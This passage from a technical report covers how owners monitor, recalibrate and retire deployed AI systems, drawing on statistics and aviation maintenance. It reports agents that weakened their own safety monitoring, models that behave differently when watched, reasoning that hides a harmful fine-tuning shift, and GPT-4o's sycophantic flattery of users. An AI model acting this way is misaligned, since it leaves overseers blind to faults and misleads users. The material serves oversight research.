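Qwen's reasoning hid the shift until 90 per cent of the training data was harmful. The same pattern appeared in its medical answers. When 75 per cent of the data was harmful, Qwen gave harmful advice on 2 per cent of new medical questions with reasoning on and 42 per cent with it off.

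A little reasoning hid most of the shift. In a separate experiment at 75 per cent, the fall was 21 points with no reasoning and 5 points after at most 256 tokens of reasoning, although that limit usually cut the model off before it had finished. Meaningless filler, such as a row of dots, also seemed to hide some of the shift, but this is less certain. Bad reasoning led to an aligned answer in only 6 of 349 cases, so the model was apparently not planning something bad and then writing a good answer. One possible explanation is that the training examples contained no reasoning, so they mainly changed how the model answers when it doesn't reason. Another is that reasoning gives the model's original safety training more influence over the answer.

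The 3-point bound was correct for the configuration Kaplan tested, but it did not cover the same weights under other reasoning settings. An owner who may later change the reasoning setting therefore needs a baseline for each setting.

The internal readings detected the shift earlier, but they did not reliably show whether it was harmful. Training on correct advice moved the power-seeking measure about twice as far as adding harmful content then did, yet it did not worsen the model's answers on self-interest. On some measures, two training runs on the same data with different random starting points differed by up to about a fifth of the full shift. An alarm based on such a reading would show that the weights had changed, but the owner would still need to compare the reading with those from harmless training to interpret it.

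These experiments used two models with 8 or 9 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading ones, and Kaplan caused the shifts deliberately. They did not include a developer's update to a served model, or a model that conceals a shift on purpose. Most of the harmful shares had only one training run. Results for the unmodified Qwen also varied by up to about 3 points between rented servers, as much as the smallest shift the test could detect. The hiding effect is too large for any of this to explain, but nobody has shown how strong it is in larger models. It is also unclear how a 12-point shift on questions designed to tempt a model translates into harm in ordinary use.

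### Testing every week

A single comparison between two dates may come too late, so the owner might test every week. Suppose each test has a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm. Over 70 weeks, roughly the median service life of 16 months, the probability of at least one false alarm from an unchanged system is

1 − 0.95^70 ≈ 0.97,

if the tests are independent. The owner should expect three or four. In practice, weekly tests that share one original sample are not fully independent. If that sample happened to contain unusually few failures, many later weeks will look bad together.

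The owner could make each test stricter. A false-alarm rate of 0.07 per cent per test keeps the chance of any false alarm over 70 weeks below 5 per cent, but detecting a rise from 0.4 to 0.9 per cent then takes about 9,200 answers a week instead of 4,050. Each test also ignores the previous weeks, even though five slightly bad weeks in a row are much stronger evidence of a rise than one.

A cumulative-sum chart, a method that factories have used since the 1950s, carries the evidence forward. It keeps a running score S, which starts at zero. After each answer,

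S_t = max(0, S_(t−1) + s_t),

where s_t is ln(p₂/p₁) for a bad answer and ln[(1 − p₂)/(1 − p₁)] for a good one. With rates of 0.4 and 0.9 per cent, a bad answer adds 0.811 and a good one subtracts 0.005, so about 161 good answers cancel one bad one. At the original rate, bad answers come once in 250 and the score keeps falling back to zero. At the higher rate they come once in 111, and the score climbs until it passes a threshold and sets off the alarm.

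The threshold sets the trade-off between false alarms and detection delay. Suppose the owner scores 1,000 answers a week and knows the original rate exactly. By standard approximations, if the threshold gives one false alarm every 70 weeks on average, monitoring detects the rise after about 1,700 answers. For one false alarm every 700 weeks, the delay is about 2,700 answers, and each further tenfold reduction in false alarms adds roughly another 1,000. The delay grows only with the logarithm of the time between false alarms, so making them much rarer adds relatively little delay.

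With a threshold of about 7.5, the chart has a 5 per cent chance of raising any false alarm in 70 weeks, and it detects the rise after about three weeks on average. Separate weekly tests of 1,000 answers take about five weeks to detect it and have a slightly higher risk of false alarms.

The delay also depends on the size of the change. If the rate jumps to 5 per cent, the same chart raises the alarm after about 220 answers, or a day and a half. If it rises only to 0.6 per cent, the average wait is about 18 weeks, because the additions for bad answers barely offset the deductions for good ones. The starting rate also has to be accurate. An owner who found 16 failures in the first 4,050 answers would estimate a rate of 0.4 per cent, but the true rate could easily be 0.6. The chart would then raise an alarm about every 18 weeks even though nothing had changed.

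### Stopping whenever one likes

A cumulative-sum chart will eventually raise a false alarm if it runs for long enough. Another kind of test limits the chance that this ever happens, and it works like a bet against the original rate. The owner starts with a value of 1, multiplies it by p₂/p₁ = 2.25 after each bad answer, and multiplies it by 0.995 after each good one. If the rate is still 0.4 per cent, the average multiplier is

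0.004 × 2.25 + 0.996 × 0.995 ≈ 1,

and it is exactly 1 without the rounding, so the bet makes no profit on average. A theorem called Ville's inequality then implies that the value has at most a one in 20 chance of ever reaching 20. The owner can look after every answer and stop at any moment, and the total risk of a false alarm never exceeds 5 per cent. Statisticians call such a test valid at any stopping time. The ordinary weekly test lacks this property, since its 5 per cent applies to a single look.

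This test works well if the rate is already too high when monitoring begins, and takes about 1,400 answers to detect a rate of 0.9 per cent. It works badly when a system deteriorates late. After 50 good weeks, the test's value would be almost zero, and it would need about 40 bad weeks to reach 20. The cumulative-sum chart avoids this problem because its score cannot fall below zero.

The owner can get most of both advantages by starting a new bet each week. With 70 bets, each starting at 1/70, the total still has at most a 5 per cent chance of ever reaching 20 on an unchanged system. A bet that starts just as the rate rises must grow 1,400-fold to reach 20 on its own, which takes about 3,300 answers. That is a few days longer than the chart takes with the same risk over 70 weeks.

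### A baseline that follows the system

All these methods compare the system with a fixed or rolling baseline. A rolling baseline, such as the previous eight weeks, adapts automatically to new products and seasons, but it also adapts to slow deterioration.

Suppose the rate of misbehaviour starts at 0.4 per cent and rises by 0.01 percentage points every week. The average rate over the previous eight weeks is then always 0.045 points below the current week's rate, because those weeks are on average four and a half weeks old. Detecting a gap that small would take more than 300,000 answers on each side of the comparison. The gap between the current week and the first week grows to 0.5 points after 50 weeks, and 4,050 answers on each side are enough to detect it.

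In *From Admission to Invariants*, Fernandez (2026) simulated an agent that gradually changed which tools it used. Over 250 steps, the share of safe choices fell from 75 towards 15 per cent. The agent never used a forbidden tool, so a check that looked only for broken rules raised no alarm. Another detector compared the agent's recent choices with its past ones. Its score rose to a peak of 0.388, then fell to 0.270 by the end. The agent was still drifting, but the past choices used for comparison had come to include the drift.

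A score based on a frozen record of the agent's first 50 steps kept rising and ended at 0.217. The two scores measure different things, so the frozen one's lower value doesn't mean it was less sensitive. The rolling score was still fairly high at the end, and Fernandez only predicts that it would eventually approach zero. The figures come from a single simulated run, but the mechanism follows from the arithmetic.

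Detection was also slow with a frozen baseline. The score passed its alarm threshold of 0.20 at step 256, when most of the change had already happened. In a run of 1,000 steps, it didn't pass the threshold until step 794.

A frozen baseline also raises alarms about harmless changes. When the shop starts selling gas hobs, the mix of questions changes permanently. The owner can use a rolling baseline for the mix of questions and a frozen one for behaviour that should stay the same, such as refusing improper refunds, and test that behaviour with a fixed set of questions. Before the owner replaces the frozen baseline, somebody should check that the new behaviour is acceptable. Otherwise any accumulated drift becomes part of the new baseline.

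Owners of open-weight models can do better by running the original version beside the current one on the same server, which removes the differences between servers that Kaplan found. A shop that rents its model can do this only while the developer keeps the original version available.

### What practitioners find difficult

The calculations above assume a definition of failure, a measurement of the original failure rate and adequate records. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, found that practitioners often lack these. The report, published by the American standards agency NIST as AI 800-4, draws on three workshops in 2025 and a review of 87 papers. About 200 outside experts and specialists from more than ten federal agencies took part. Two reviewers sorted the participants' comments by theme, and the team sorted excerpts from the papers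 in the same way. This method can identify the problems people in the field mention, but not how common or serious each one is.

Several of the obstacles affect the things needed to run a test. Participants asked whether anyone had established a performance baseline, and wanted agreed thresholds for action. One asked, "How to detect when a model becomes stale?" High-quality reference answers are often missing, and true outcomes may arrive late, cost too much to obtain or never become available. Detecting slow changes requires long records, but in large systems the logs are scattered across many machines and services.

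Monitoring also faces human and financial obstacles. Participants said users tend to ignore pop-up surveys unless they are unhappy, so a rise in complaints may partly reflect who chose to reply. Reading conversations for signs of failure can invade users' privacy, and human reviewers are expensive and may not keep up with the traffic. Companies have little incentive to report incidents. Some participants did not know what their organisation planned to do after an anomaly, and detecting a problem quickly helps little if staff do not know how to respond.

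Rao and colleagues also list models that behave differently under observation, a problem related to evaluation awareness, which extra answers do not cure.

NIST's *New Report*, a summary that accompanied the document in March 2026, lists how often to monitor as an open question. The right frequency depends on how much harm can occur before the alarm. Suppose the kitchen shop's assistant handles 10,000 conversations a day, and its rate of bad answers rises from 0.4 to 0.9 per cent, both in real use and in tests. If the owner scores 1,000 answers a week, the chart takes about three weeks to detect the rise, and customers receive about 1,000 extra bad answers in the meantime. If the owner scores 10,000 a week, detection takes two days and customers receive about 100. The faster detection requires ten times the testing, which is easier to justify when a bad answer could lead to a gas leak than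 when it would only delay a refund.

### Monitors that read internal activity

Most monitoring examines what a model writes, including its written reasoning. According to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), Anthropic's researchers expect this to become less effective because more capable models can do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic therefore considers monitors that inspect a model's internal activations more urgent.

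One way to build such a monitor is to translate the activations into text, as Anthropic did to find Claude's unspoken suspicions of being tested. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) trains two copies of a model together, one to describe an activation in words and the other to reconstruct the activation from that description alone. If the reconstruction is close, the description must carry much of the information in the original activation.

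The training rewards accurate reconstruction but does not directly reward explanations for being true or readable. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore used independent methods to check what the translations revealed in their case studies. Checking every alarm this way is harder in a busy service.

Internal monitors need the same calibration as behavioural tests, including repeated readings of an unchanged model and readings taken after introducing faults of known size. The nonspecific readings in Kaplan's experiments show how misleading an uncalibrated monitor could be after an ordinary update.

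A monitor can also stop working without anyone noticing. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) describes agents at OpenAI that took routine coding instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. A disabled monitor produces the same clean record as a working monitor on a safe system. To tell the two apart, the owner can regularly plant known failures in the traffic and count how many the monitor flags. If it flags 90 of 100, it probably catches between 82 and 95 per cent of failures like those. The owner needs this detection rate to calculate any zero-failure bound. If the monitor stops working, the next check will show it flagging none of the planted failures. Planted failures might have revealed the gap in Anthropic's classifier well before eleven months had passed, if some had gone through the unprotected part of the traffic.

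## Should a system be retired by age, by condition or when a better one exists?

Even an owner who monitors a system well needs a rule for when to retire it. An age limit retires it on a set date or after a set amount of use, whatever its condition. A condition rule keeps it in service until a measurement crosses a threshold. A replacement rule keeps it in service until something better is available. Most developers of language models seem to follow a replacement rule, since they tend to retire versions after buyers have switched away from them. Airlines and navies have been comparing age limits with condition rules since the 1960s.

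### Six curves from United Airlines

Airlines used to overhaul parts after a fixed number of hours because they assumed older parts fail more often. To check whether reliability suffered as it lengthened these intervals, United Airlines plotted the conditional failure rate of many components against time since manufacture, overhaul or repair. *Reliability-Centered Maintenance* (Nowlan and Heap, 1978) sorted the curves into six patterns.

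| Pattern | Conditional failure rate as the item gets older | Share of items |
|---|---|---|
| A | High at first, then low and steady, then rising sharply (the "bathtub curve") | 4% |
| B | Steady or slowly rising, then rising sharply | 2% |
| C | Slowly rising, with no age at which wear-out begins | 5% |
| D | Low at first, then quickly reaching a steady level | D, E and F together: 89% |
| E | The same at every age | |
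| F | High at first, then steady or very slowly rising | |

Only patterns A and B, which cover 6 per cent of the items, have a clear age at which wear-out begins. Nowlan and Heap put the share that might benefit from an age limit at 11 per cent, but that includes pattern C, for which they usually advised against a limit. For the other 89 per cent, a limit cannot lower the failure rate and may raise it, because newly overhauled items often fail early. Suppose a component has a 1 per cent chance of failing each month, but 3 per cent in the first month after an overhaul. An airline with 100 of these components would have about 12 failures a year without overhauls, and about 14 if it overhauled each component once a year.

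Simple parts such as tyres and brake pads tend to wear out in one main way at a fairly predictable age. A complex item such as an engine can fail in many ways, each with its own typical age, so its overall failure rate looks roughly steady as it gets older. An AI system is more like the engine because it can age in several ways at once. Its owner can still set expiry dates for individual parts. For example, the kitchen shop's instructions to its assistant about a summer sale should expire when the sale ends.

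Nobody seems to have published curves like United's for AI systems in service. The median service life of 16 months can't replace them, because it measures when developers chose to retire their versions and isn't evidence that systems start to fail after that age. Nowlan and Heap complained about the same confusion in aviation. An engine "life" of 2,000 hours might mean that no engine fails before then, that half of engines have failed by then, or that one part of the engine has a 2,000-hour limit.

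### What a flat curve can hide

The conditional failure rate describes only the items that have survived, so it can hide ageing. Suppose half the pumps in a fleet are fragile, with a 20 per cent chance of failing in their first year, and half are robust, with a 2 per cent chance. Every pump's risk then grows by a tenth each year. In the first year, 11 per cent of the pumps fail. By the third year, each surviving pump is about a fifth more likely to fail than when it was new, but so many of the fragile ones have already failed that the rate among the survivors is still 11 per cent. AI systems still running after several years may likewise be unusually good ones, if owners retired the worst early.

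A curve also ends at the oldest age anybody has observed. If an airline replaces a part at 2,000 hours, its records cannot show what would happen at 3,000. Reliabilityweb's *U.S. Navy Analysis of Submarine Maintenance Data* explains that the Navy traditionally set its age limits well before it expected components to wear out. When its engineers later abolished many of these limits, they called the savings "avoided" costs because failure rates might still rise at ages no component had reached.

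Their results also differed from United's. Among 52 types of submarine component, 71 per cent settled into a steady failure rate, 12 per cent wore out at an identifiable age and 17 per cent became steadily less reliable. An earlier Navy study, from 1982, found an identifiable wear-out age in 20 per cent of components on surface ships, which analysts blamed partly on corrosion at sea. Reliable's *The Six Failure Patterns* therefore warns against treating United's percentages as industry-wide averages. Those percentages are also shares of item types, so they do not show what share of failures, or of dangerous failures, comes from wear.

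The failure pattern can even depend on which repairs engineers treat as resetting a device's age. When the Navy's engineers counted only planned overhauls, a device that smooths out pressure surges seemed to deteriorate gradually. When they also counted some unplanned repairs, Reliabilityweb reports, failures rose sharply at 133 months, the age at which a rubber bladder inside the device wore out. An AI system raises the same problem because it has several ages at once, and its owner might find a different failure pattern for each.

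### Restarting instead of replacing

Some programs get worse the longer they run, even though nobody changes them. Engineers call this software ageing, using the term more narrowly than Parnas did. A program may keep allocating memory that it never releases, or small errors may add up.

In February 1991, a Patriot air-defence battery at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia had been running for about 100 hours. It counted time in tenths of a second, but its stored value for a tenth was too small by about 0.000000095 seconds. After 3.6 million ticks, the error had grown to about 0.34 seconds, long enough for an incoming Scud missile to travel more than half a kilometre. The radar searched for the missile in the wrong place, so the battery did not fire, and 28 American soldiers died. A restart would have reset the error to zero. The army had warned crews about "very long run times" but had not given them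 a specific limit.

An age limit is the right rule for this kind of fault, because the risk grows with the time since the last restart, and a restart reliably removes it. The best interval depends on what a restart costs. Let r be that cost, and suppose the expected harm per day grows by g for every day since the last restart. With a restart every T days, the average daily cost is

r/T + gT/2,

which is lowest when T = √(2r/g). Suppose that clearing the shop assistant's notes costs £200 in staff time, and that each further day of accumulated notes adds £1 to the daily cost of its mistakes. The shop should clear them every 20 days, at an average cost of £20 a day. Clearing them weekly would cost about £32 a day, and every two months about £33.

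The formula assumes that harm keeps growing at the same pace. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments on agents that learn from experience, most of the rise in harmful behaviour came early. If harm then levels off, a monthly reset gives only a few safer days, and the owner would do better to change what the agent stores. A restart also doesn't fix the underlying fault. The Patriot's clock error stayed in the program until corrected software reached Dhahran, the day after the attack.

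### Retiring by condition

The US Navy used to replace the hydraulic cylinders in its Trident submarines' torpedo tubes every 160 months. An engineer found no link between the cylinders' age and their failures, but regular pressure and timing tests detected deterioration early enough to repair them. According to Reliabilityweb, the Navy dropped the age limit and avoided an estimated $2.3 million in costs.

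Replacing items by condition suits those whose lifespans vary widely. In an example from NASA (2008), testers ran thirty identical ball bearings until they failed, and the bearings' lifespans varied so much that no single replacement age would have worked. NASA still recommends replacing parts by age where they corrode, erode or suffer fatigue, or where records show a clear link between age and reliability.

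Clark, Min and colleagues (2025), in *What Quality Engineers Need to Know about Degradation Models*, describe condition by a degradation path, D(t), which is the amount of deterioration at time t. The item fails when the path first reaches a threshold D₀:

T = min{t : D(t) ≥ D₀}.

For a tyre, D might be the depth of tread worn away. For a telecommunications laser, it is the extra current needed to keep the light constant, and engineers in one study counted the laser as failed at a 10 per cent increase. The threshold is a choice, and Clark and colleagues stress that different thresholds can give very different failure times for the same paths. If an assistant's rate of bad answers starts at 0.4 per cent and rises by 0.01 percentage points a week, it would be retired after 20 weeks with a threshold of 0.6 per cent and after 50 weeks with a threshold of 0.9 per cent.

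The owner can only estimate the path from measurements, which contain random error. If the shop scores 1,000 answers a week, an assistant with a true rate of 0.6 per cent has about a 15 per cent chance of scoring 0.9 per cent or worse in any given week. Degradation models usually assume that the path never falls, because physical damage accumulates, but an AI system can recover, for example when an update improves it or a difficult season ends. The owner could therefore wait until the measurement has stayed above the threshold for several weeks before retiring the system, but harm may occur during the wait.

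### How much warning is enough?

Retiring a system by condition can prevent harm only if something measurable changes before the system fails. Nowlan and Heap called such a change a potential failure. The standard example is a crack in a metal part, which an inspector can see before the part breaks. Engineers must be able to define and detect the change, and the interval between it and the failure must be reasonably consistent.

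Suppose the shop's assistant starts to leave warnings out of its advice on gas hobs, and a harmful answer follows ten days later. The shop tests the assistant weekly and takes two days to analyse the results. In the worst case, the first omission comes just after a test. The next test is seven days later, the results arrive on day nine, and the shop has one day to act. If W is the warning interval, I the interval between tests and A the time for analysis, the time left in the worst case is

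W − I − A.

A shop that needs three days to switch to another system must therefore test at least every five days.

This also assumes that every test detects the sign. If each test has only an 80 per cent chance of doing so, in the worst case weekly testing misses it one time in five, because the following test comes on day 14. Testing every two days gives three chances to get a result with at least two days to spare. The risk of missing all three is below 1 per cent, if one miss does not make the next more likely. But small weekly samples may not detect the sign within ten days at all. With 1,000 scored answers a week, the cumulative-sum chart described earlier took about three weeks to detect a rise from 0.4 to 0.9 per cent.

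Inspectors can also check an item more often as its condition worsens. United's mechanics examined the first-stage guide vanes in the Boeing 747's engines every 600 hours. If they found moderate burn-through, the next inspection came after 200 hours. Worse damage shortened the interval to 75 hours, and the worst to 30, which was allowed only once so that the aircraft could fly back for repair. An AI system's owner can likewise test more often after a doubtful result, which costs less than testing intensively all the time.

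How much warning the owner gets depends on how the system is ageing. Slow changes in the world usually give the most warning, provided that the owner sees the outcomes before harm occurs. The shop also knows when it will start selling gas hobs, so it can test its assistant on them beforehand. Accumulated memory often gives warning too, because the owner can count how many facts have gone missing. But it can also fail abruptly, as in the customer-service simulation where one highly rated refund changed the agent's behaviour.

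A fault in new serving software usually gives no warning, because the system's behaviour changes as soon as the software is running. A new attack gives its first victim no warning, although other owners may hear about it in time to respond. A hidden fault gives no warning until something triggers it, unless the trigger is a date or event that the owner can foresee and test. In these three cases, a rule that retires a system based on its condition can shorten the harm but cannot prevent the first failure.

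Back-up equipment needs a different check, because a crew may not notice that it has failed until they need it. Nowlan and Heap scheduled inspections to find out whether such equipment still worked. Safety filters need the same check because they too can fail unnoticed, as the eleven-month gap in Anthropic's classifier showed.

### Comparing a system with its successor

A system in good condition may still be worth replacing if a safer one exists, but a new system has little or no record. Ten million clean conversations rule out failure rates above 3 in ten million for the old system. Ten thousand clean tests of its successor rule out only rates above 3 in 10,000, which is a thousand times higher. These are upper limits on the true rates, so the successor could be ten times safer than the old system and still have the higher limit. To match the old system's limit, it would need ten million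 clean conversations. That is 1,000 days of the shop's traffic, or about twice the median service life, so an owner who insisted on equal records would hardly ever switch.

Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, worked out how much an assessor can borrow from the old system's record. Let c be the assessor's confidence that the new system fails no more often than the old one. If the assessor knows the old system's failure probability, p, the expected failure probability of the untested new system is at most

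1 − (1 − p)c.

With p = 0.001 and c = 0.9, this is about 0.10, or a hundred times worse than the old system. The method, again conservative Bayesian inference, puts the remaining tenth of the assessor's belief on a system that fails every time. A few tests are enough to rule out such a system. If the assessor is 99 per cent sure that the old system's failure probability is no higher than 0.001, ten tests of the new one without a failure bring the worst case down to about 0.005, and a thousand bring it to 0.00104. Further tests cannot bring it below 0.001 unless the assessor has reason to believe that the old system may be better than that.

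The same method applies to the shop. Suppose the owner is 95 per cent sure that the old assistant fails no more than 3 times in ten million, and 90 per cent sure that the successor is no worse. After 10,000 clean tests, the successor's expected failure rate is at most about 6 in a million. If the owner is only 50 per cent sure that the successor is no worse, the limit rises to about 33 in a million. Without any evidence from the old assistant, a uniform prior and the same tests give an expected rate of 100 in a million. The old record helps, but most of its value depends on how sure the owner is that the successor is no worse.

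Littlewood and colleagues also warn that an assessor who is certain a new system is no worse than the old one can be too optimistic if they start from the same beliefs about both, even though this may seem cautious. The developer may have made a fault rarer without removing it, and testing can more easily miss a rarer fault. Suppose the old system was equally likely to be perfect or to fail one time in ten, and that in the second case the developer has reduced the rate to one in 1,000. After a thousand clean tests, an assessor using the old beliefs would practically rule out a rate of one in ten and conclude that the new system is perfect. But a system that fails once in 1,000 uses has a 37 per cent chance of passing all the tests, so the correct probability that the new system is faulty is still about 27 per cent.

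### Are newer models safer?

The value of c should depend partly on how often new releases are less safe, and two studies from 2026 give different impressions of this. In *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs*, Ford, Van Doren and Dix (2026) gave the same 726 adversarial prompts, half of them with images, to four models and later to their successors. Human raters judged how harmful the replies were.

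| Older model and successor | Successful attacks, older | Successful attacks, newer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and GPT-5 | 4–7% | 26–27% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 and 4.5 | under 3% | 19–20% |
| Pixtral 12B and Pixtral Large | 63–72% | 50–60% |
| Qwen VL Plus and Qwen Omni | 32–36% | 34–35% |

The ranges cover prompts with and without images. By these rates, two of the four families became clearly more vulnerable, one improved and one hardly changed. The sizes of these changes are uncertain because the paper's summary gives increases of 8 per cent for GPT and 10 per cent for Claude, much smaller than the rates it reports imply. The two rounds also used different numbers of raters, 17 and then 12. The newer GPT and Claude models refused fewer requests outright, which may account for part of the change.

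*The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) found more stability between model versions. The study tested 21 open-weight models on four standard sets of prompts, measuring how often each refused harmless requests and complied with harmful ones. From Llama 2 to Llama 3.1, refusals of harmless prompts rose only from 6.6 to 8.6 per cent on one of the sets, and harmful replies stayed below 0.12 per cent. Qwen models had consistently low refusal rates, and their rate of harmful replies fell slightly between versions 1.5 and 2.5.

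Differences between model families were much larger. On another set of prompts, DeepSeek-R1-7B complied with 30 per cent of harmful requests and Llama-3-8B with 0.3 per cent. An owner who switches to another developer's model therefore has less reason to expect it to be about as safe as the old one.

The evidence for stability within families is limited. With so few generations, the differences between families were not statistically significant when compared with the variation inside each family (p = 0.07 for refusals and 0.14 for harmful replies). The prompts also seem to have been too easy to reveal much change in Llama, whose harmful replies were already close to zero. Ford and colleagues used attacks written by professional testers, which left more room for a difference to appear. Al Hasan and Biswas say their data cannot show whether future generations will be as stable. Two of four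 families got worse in the harder test, so an owner should not start out 90 per cent confident that a model is an improvement merely because it is newer.

An average can also hide a decline in the work a particular owner needs. Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026), in *Test Before You Deploy*, gave 25 programming prompts to seven Claude models. Results remained mostly stable between versions for code that handled logins and database queries, but not for tasks that required a strict data format, where some newer models failed. The test was small and manual, with three to five runs of each prompt. Chishti and colleagues propose that owners write down what their application needs, test each kind of risk separately, and block an update if any category falls short. One of their example conditions is that none of the generated code violates security rules. This condition is weaker than it sounds, because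 100 tests without a violation rule out only failure rates above 3 per cent.

Owners can collect more relevant evidence by sending copies of real requests to the successor without showing its replies to customers. If the shop did this for a month, scored 300,000 replies and found no failures, it could rule out failure rates above one in 100,000. This tests the successor on questions customers actually ask, but it does not show how they would have responded to its replies.

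### When is switching worth the cost?

A safer successor may still not be worth adopting if the switch is expensive or the gain is small. Regol, Schwinn and colleagues (2025), in *When to retrain a machine learning model*, studied this trade-off for predictive models. Suppose a bank's model checks N payments a month, each mistake costs e, and retraining costs K. Define α as K/(eN), the cost of retraining relative to a month in which the model gets everything wrong. The total cost is then

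eN × [α × (number of retrainings) + (sum of the monthly error rates)].

If the retraining cost α is 0.9, the bank plans for ten months, and each extra month of recent data improves a new model by at most one percentage point, retraining would cost more than it saves. A model trained in the fifth month would be at most five points better than the original, and the bank would use it for six months, so it would save at most 0.05 × 6 = 0.3, compared with the cost of 0.9.

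On a dataset of Australian electricity prices, the best schedule, chosen with perfect foresight, had no retrainings when α was 0.9 and an average of 5.6 when α was 0.1. A standard drift alarm led to about one retraining in both cases because it does not account for cost. Regol and colleagues' method forecasts the errors of current and future models, with uncertainty estimates, and compares the total cost of retraining with that of waiting. It had the lowest total cost of any practical method on six of seven datasets. An adjustable setting controls how cautious it is. In the experiments, the method compared the costs that retraining and waiting each had only a 5 per cent chance of exceeding.

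The same reasoning extends to replacing a whole system. Let h₁ be the expected daily harm from the old system, h₂ that from its successor, S the cost of switching and D the number of days the owner expects to use the successor. Switching now is better than never switching if

(h₁ − h₂) × D > S.

Suppose the shop's old assistant causes £100 of harm a day, mostly in wrongful refunds. Its successor has an 80 per cent chance of causing £40 a day and a 20 per cent chance of causing £250, so its expected harm is £82 a day. Over 400 days, switching saves £7,200 on average and costs £5,000, an expected net gain of £2,200.

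Waiting for evidence may be better still. Suppose a 30-day trial costs £500 and shows which kind the successor is, so the shop switches only if the result is good. If it is, the shop saves £60 a day for 370 days, or £17,200 after the cost of switching. With a 20 per cent chance of a bad result, and after paying for the trial, the expected gain is £13,260, six times the gain from switching immediately.

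This advantage nearly disappears if the shop can return to the old assistant. Suppose it switches at once, discovers any problem within 30 days, and can go back for £1,000. The expected gain is then £13,100, almost the same as from waiting. Waiting is therefore worth much less when a rollback is possible, and whether a rented model can be rolled back depends on the developer. An owner who delays until the old version's shutdown date has no time left for a trial and no old version to return to.

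### When the harm could be irreversible

These calculations assume that later savings can offset any harm, which is reasonable for refunds but not for deaths. Nowlan and Heap separated financial losses from danger to people. If a failure would only cost money, maintenance had to be worth its price. If a failure could endanger people, maintenance had to reduce the risk to an acceptable level, and if it could not, the designers had to change the equipment. When information was missing, they made a cautious first decision and revised it as experience accumulated.

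When harms are rare and severe, the decision to retire a system often depends on who has to prove what. Suppose an assistant has answered 30,000 questions about gas without giving dangerous advice, and its owner considers a rate of one in a million acceptable. The record rules out rates above one in 10,000. If somebody must show that the assistant exceeds the limit before it is retired, it stays in service, because there is no sign of a failure. If the owner must first show that it meets the limit, it has to stop answering these questions, because the proof would take three million clean answers, or 82 years at 100 gas questions a day.

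The stricter burden is easier to defend when the harm is irreversible and stopping the system causes little disruption. At one failure in 10,000, the assistant would give three or four dangerous answers a year, and the shop can avoid them by passing gas questions to a trained employee and leaving the rest to the assistant. The argument is weaker when stopping is also dangerous. A hospital that switches off a sepsis model because nobody has proved it safe may miss patients whom the model would have caught. A fair assessment would compare the model with what the staff would do without it.

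Some regulators put the burden of proof on the new system. Littlewood and colleagues cite French railway law, under which a change must leave safety at least as high as before, and a simplified American procedure that requires a new medical device to be substantially equivalent to one already on sale. Such rules guard against a worse successor, but they can also keep a system with known faults in service while evidence about its replacement is gathered. If the old system's known failures are irreversible too, the old system should have to meet the same standard, and the owner may have to restrict both systems until one of them does.

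Age limits are also useful where a failure would be dangerous and nobody can monitor the item's condition. For such components, Reliabilityweb recommends lengthening the limit, rather than abolishing it, when the records show no wear-out. For an AI system, it makes more sense to set an expiry date for the approval than for the weights. The tests behind the approval become less relevant as usage changes and attackers learn, whereas the weights do not become dangerous on a particular day. If the approval lapses after six months, somebody has to repeat the tests with current attacks and questions before the system can continue operating.

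## What evidence have actual withdrawals rested on?

Developers mostly retire old AI systems to make room for new versions. In the best-documented cases where a company or government stopped a system because of a fault, it acted on complaints, an outside report or a small number of incidents, not because a measured failure rate had crossed a limit set in advance. Two of these systems had been in service for only a few days.

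### Scheduled retirements

According to *Model deprecations*, Anthropic schedules model retirements "to ensure capacity for new model releases". A model occupies expensive chips even when few people use it. Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice.

OpenAI's *Deprecations* says that a batch of retirements announced in September 2025 was meant to improve reliability and help developers choose the right model, and that use of the old models was declining. An OpenAI email reproduced in *Deprecation notice* gives almost the same reasons for shutdowns in 2026. Google's *Gemini deprecations* lists dates and replacements without reasons. But when Google limited its Gemini 2.5 models to existing users in September 2026, it said the limit would help it keep enough capacity.

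OpenAI and Anthropic both say on these pages that they retire older models as "safer and more capable" ones launch, but neither attributes a listed retirement to a safety fault. OpenAI normally gives six months' notice for a generally available model, but reserves the right to give less if safety or compliance requires it. It gave only three months for the last versions of GPT-4o, without saying why. GPT-4.1 and two smaller models got the same dates, which looks more like a routine clear-out than a response to a fault in one of them.

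Google Cloud has come closest to an age limit. It says it retired four versions of Gemini 1.5 exactly one year after release. In August 2025, Google Cloud's *Model versions and lifecycle* also gave Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash a retirement date of 17 June 2026, one year after release. Google later moved that date to 16 October at the earliest, and did not link either date to the models' safety. Anthropic seems to treat a year as a minimum, because the earliest possible retirement dates it lists are about a year after release.

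A developer can also retire a version soon after releasing it. Google released Gemini 4 Argon on 13 October 2026. Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, which copies Google's announcements, shows that Google deprecated it on 1 December and said that all requests would go to a newer model from 15 December. Argon will then have been in service for nine weeks. These decisions fit the inference from Zhang and colleagues' lifetime data that developers usually retire versions because they are obsolete.

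### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began to release an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people used each week. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the release was complete on Friday 25 April, and by Sunday 27 April OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the system's instructions that night to limit the damage, and on Monday it began a rollback that took about 24 hours. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) reports that widespread complaints from users preceded the rollback.

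Before the release, some expert testers told OpenAI that the update's behaviour felt slightly off. But the automated tests generally looked good, and a small group of users who tried the update in a live comparison seemed to like it. None of the release tests measured sycophancy, and the safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users. OpenAI went ahead because users had responded well, and later said this was "the wrong call".

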